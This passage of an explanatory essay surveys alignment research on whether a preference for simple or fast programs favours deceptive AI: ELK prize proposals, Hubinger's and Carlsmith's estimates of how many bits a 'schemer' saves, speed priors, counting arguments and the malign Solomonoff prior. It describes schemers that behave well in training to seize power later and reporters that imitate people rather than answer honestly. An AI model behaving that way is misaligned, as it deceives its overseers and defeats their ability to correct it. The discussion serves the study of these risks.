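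The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, then invited other people to try. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One family of proposals would compress the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer questions but not to predict what a person will see. The counterexample is a compressor that simulates the person and stores only the person's likely answers, in the shortest possible code. This is shorter than any honest summary because it discards everything that means nothing to people. The Center isn't sure that any computer could do this, since the simplest version would have to list every possible world. It also grants that the proposal makes dishonesty harder.

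Another family of proposals would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalize only the difference between one reporter and the next. This amounts to changing the decoder. Once the first reporter is honest, its length no longer adds to the penalty, and later reporters stay honest by default. Updating the dictionary might take a million bits, while bringing in a human simulator would take 10 billion. The Center objects that a predictor may start to use an entirely new way of predicting alongside the old one. The dictionary for the new way could be longer than a human simulator, and the reporter with the smallest penalty would then be honest about the old half of the predictor's reasoning and imitate people for the new half.

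Christiano and colleagues say that if they had a powerful AI and little time, they would train many reporters under different penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that imitates people would rarely report tampering when people wouldn't. This rule works only if at least one reporter is honest, but nobody has to know beforehand which penalty will produce it.

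### How many bits would scheming save?

Unlike a reporter that imitates people, a schemer behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a preference for simplicity could favour schemers. He examined two scenarios because, he stressed, researchers understand the inductive biases of machine learning poorly. In the first, the result of training depends heavily on the path training takes. In the second, it hardly does, so one can simply ask which possible model is simplest.

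In the second scenario, Hubinger compares models by adding up the lengths of a model's picture of the world, its procedure for pursuing goals and the goal itself. He assumes that the first two lengths are the same for every model. An honest model must have the goal its designers intended. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training serves nearly all of them, so training can produce a schemer with a very simple one.

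The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this reasoning in *Scheming AIs* (2023), where he first asked what "simple" means. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and that length depends on the language. Carlsmith doesn't think one can dismiss the difference between languages as a mere constant, because it isn't clear when such constants matter. He mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters a network needs to encode an algorithm. This avoids the choice of programming language but ties the measure to one kind of network.

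Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simple goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to pretend to be honest, so it can only save parameters in specifying which concept is its goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, a 50-bit address can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion.

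Whether so small a saving matters depends on why training favours simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters for other uses. If that is the only reason, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matters. But if training produced each model with probability $2^{-L}$, saving 50 bits would multiply the odds by about $10^{15}$, however large the rest of the model was. As with the exception in the scan classifier, nobody can tell how much the bits matter without knowing how strongly training favours short models.

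The length of a goal's address also depends on the decoder. In Carlsmith's illustration, a model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with the intended goal at position 12,634 and some goals that would motivate scheming among the first 100. Specifying the intended goal's position takes 14 bits, while specifying a position among the first 100 takes 7, so the schemer saves 7 bits. If the list were in a different order, the intended goal might be at position 1. Nobody knows in what order, if any, a trained network stores its concepts. Perhaps the concepts that matter most during training are the easiest to reach, but Carlsmith points out that this would also help the intended goal, which comes up constantly in training.

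He adds that a strong preference for simple goals would have an odd consequence. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce a model with that goal even if all its tasks were about gold coins. He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path training takes. The argument also leaves room for some ordinary goals to be simple. In 2023, Hubinger and others suggested that predicting the next word is a goal simple enough to compete with the simplest long-term ones, and they were comparatively optimistic about models trained only to predict text for that reason.

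### The price of plotting

A schemer needs extra computation, and possibly extra parameters, to work out when to cooperate and when to defect. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* summarizes Hubinger's view that deceptive models are simpler but slower, and that penalizing computation would reduce performance too much to be practical. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* disputes this and argues that a combined preference for short and fast programs would probably work against deception.

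The answer depends on how running time is weighed against description length. Armstrong and Mindermann define two measures, one that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length and another that adds the running time itself. Suppose a schemer's goal is 7 bits shorter than an honest model's, but its plotting adds 1,000 steps to a computation of a billion. The logarithm rises by about a millionth of a bit, so the first measure still favors the schemer by about 7 bits. The second measure favors the honest model by 993. Both definitions are reasonable, and no theorem establishes which one, if either, describes ordinary training. Engineers can also add a penalty for running time, and then the question is how much performance they are willing to give up.

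Hubinger once thought that the size of a circuit might be a measure of simplicity that reliably rules out deception. He has since written that such a measure seems out of reach to him, and he now expects more from experiments.

### Counting schemers

Comparing the intended goal with only the simplest scheming goal leaves out all the others. If the intended goal has a 14-bit address, its weight is $2^{-14}$. If nearly every other goal would motivate scheming, and the code wastes no codewords, the scheming goals together have almost all the remaining weight, and the odds are about 16,000 to one in their favour. This total is large because there are so many scheming goals, and the simplest one contributes little to it.

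*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of such reasoning: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning as a case for expecting schemers. They argue that it would also predict massive overfitting in neural networks, because far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both. Since large networks usually generalize well, they conclude that a count alone is a poor guide to what training finds. They also doubt that a network has a goal separate from its behaviour that training could pick from a list.

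Counting random bit strings instead of functions removes the absurd prediction about overfitting, because it gives a program of L bits a weight of $2^{-L}$, as with the coin tosses behind the Kraft inequality. But the count then depends on a decoder, and it is no longer clear that schemers get more weight than other models. Critics also object that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit with a fixed size, structure and running time, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. For such a circuit, the relevant count would be of parameter settings, and nobody knows how many settings produce a schemer. Carlsmith advises keeping the number of schemers separate from their simplicity, since there can be many schemers without any one of them being simple.

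Another reply to Belrose and Pope is that engineers avoid overfitting today because they spent years learning how. Someone who predicted overfitting before those techniques existed would have been right to worry, and nobody has had comparable practice with schemers. This is a fair point about their example, but the number of possible schemers is still very weak evidence that training will produce one until someone explains how training selects among possible models. Belrose and Pope have shown this, but they haven't shown that scheming is improbable.

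### Programs that contain agents

One of these arguments concerns Solomonoff induction, which gives every program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report on latent knowledge, argued that some of the most heavily weighted programs may contain agents with their own aims. Mark Xu explained the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

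A short program can simulate a whole universe if the laws of that universe are simple. Some such universes would contain intelligent beings. These beings might work out that somebody elsewhere uses Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and that the hypotheses it considers include a program that simulates their universe and reads its output from some conspicuous place. They could then make that place show correct predictions of the other party's data until a false one would serve their purposes.

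The argument works only if their program is short enough to compete with an honest one. Suppose an honest program takes 1,000 bits to specify the laws of our universe and 500 bits to locate our camera in it. The rival takes 1,000 bits for its own laws, 50 bits for the conspicuous places, and 300 bits to pick out our camera's imitation from the many observers the beings imitate there. Picking out the imitation takes fewer bits than locating the real camera because the beings imitate only observers whose decisions they care about, while the honest program must pick out our camera from everything in the universe. The rival is then 150 bits shorter, so it gets about $10^{45}$ times the weight. These figures are invented, and the argument depends on whether the real ones would be similar.

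Unlike an exception that someone adds to a scan classifier, the beings' betrayal takes no extra bits, because it follows from what they want and running the simulation produces it. Similarly, in Hubinger's argument, a schemer's reasons for behaving well come from its goal and don't have to be listed. The limit on Solomonoff induction's errors still holds, so the beings can't mislead it forever, but they may need to do so only once.

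Some replies question whether the beings would bother to interfere. It is hard to see, for example, what anyone would gain by corrupting the 64-bit strings that somebody examines when using the method to check a random number generator. Other replies suggest favoring fast programs. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* asks why that wouldn't solve the problem, given that somebody would still have to simulate the beings.

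Penalizing running time would solve part of the problem. If simulating a universe takes $10^{120}$ steps, adding the logarithm of the running time raises the rival's total from 1,350 to about 1,749 bits. The honest program also simulates a universe, so its total rises by the same 399 bits and remains higher than the rival's. But a rough predictor that knows some regularities and simulates no universe might take 1,600 bits and a billion steps, for a total of 1,630 bits, which is lower than both. Its predictions would be only approximately right.

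The choice of universal machine also affects whether the rival program outweighs the honest one. A change of machine can easily reverse a lead of 150 bits, and the honest program would win on a machine with a short command for our own universe. But every universal machine can run the rival, so it has some weight on all of them. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that Solomonoff induction contributes little to the original argument, and that a more general one can replace that part. If so, choosing a better machine would not be enough to escape the worry.

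Cole Wyeth had been unconvinced by the argument but took it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). He notes that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer, so it has no bias towards hypotheses in which a computer inside the world makes its predictions. Yet anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it. Wyeth regards this as a kind of mistake in the prior and thinks an attacker could exploit mistakes of this sort. He still has many reservations about whether the attack would work.

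A commenter on the same post is more doubtful and predicts that the argument will fail once somebody tries to make it precise. The commenter also notes that any real machine would have to use an approximation, and the argument may not apply to it. If the approximation is too limited to simulate a universe containing intelligent beings, such beings would have no opportunity to interfere.
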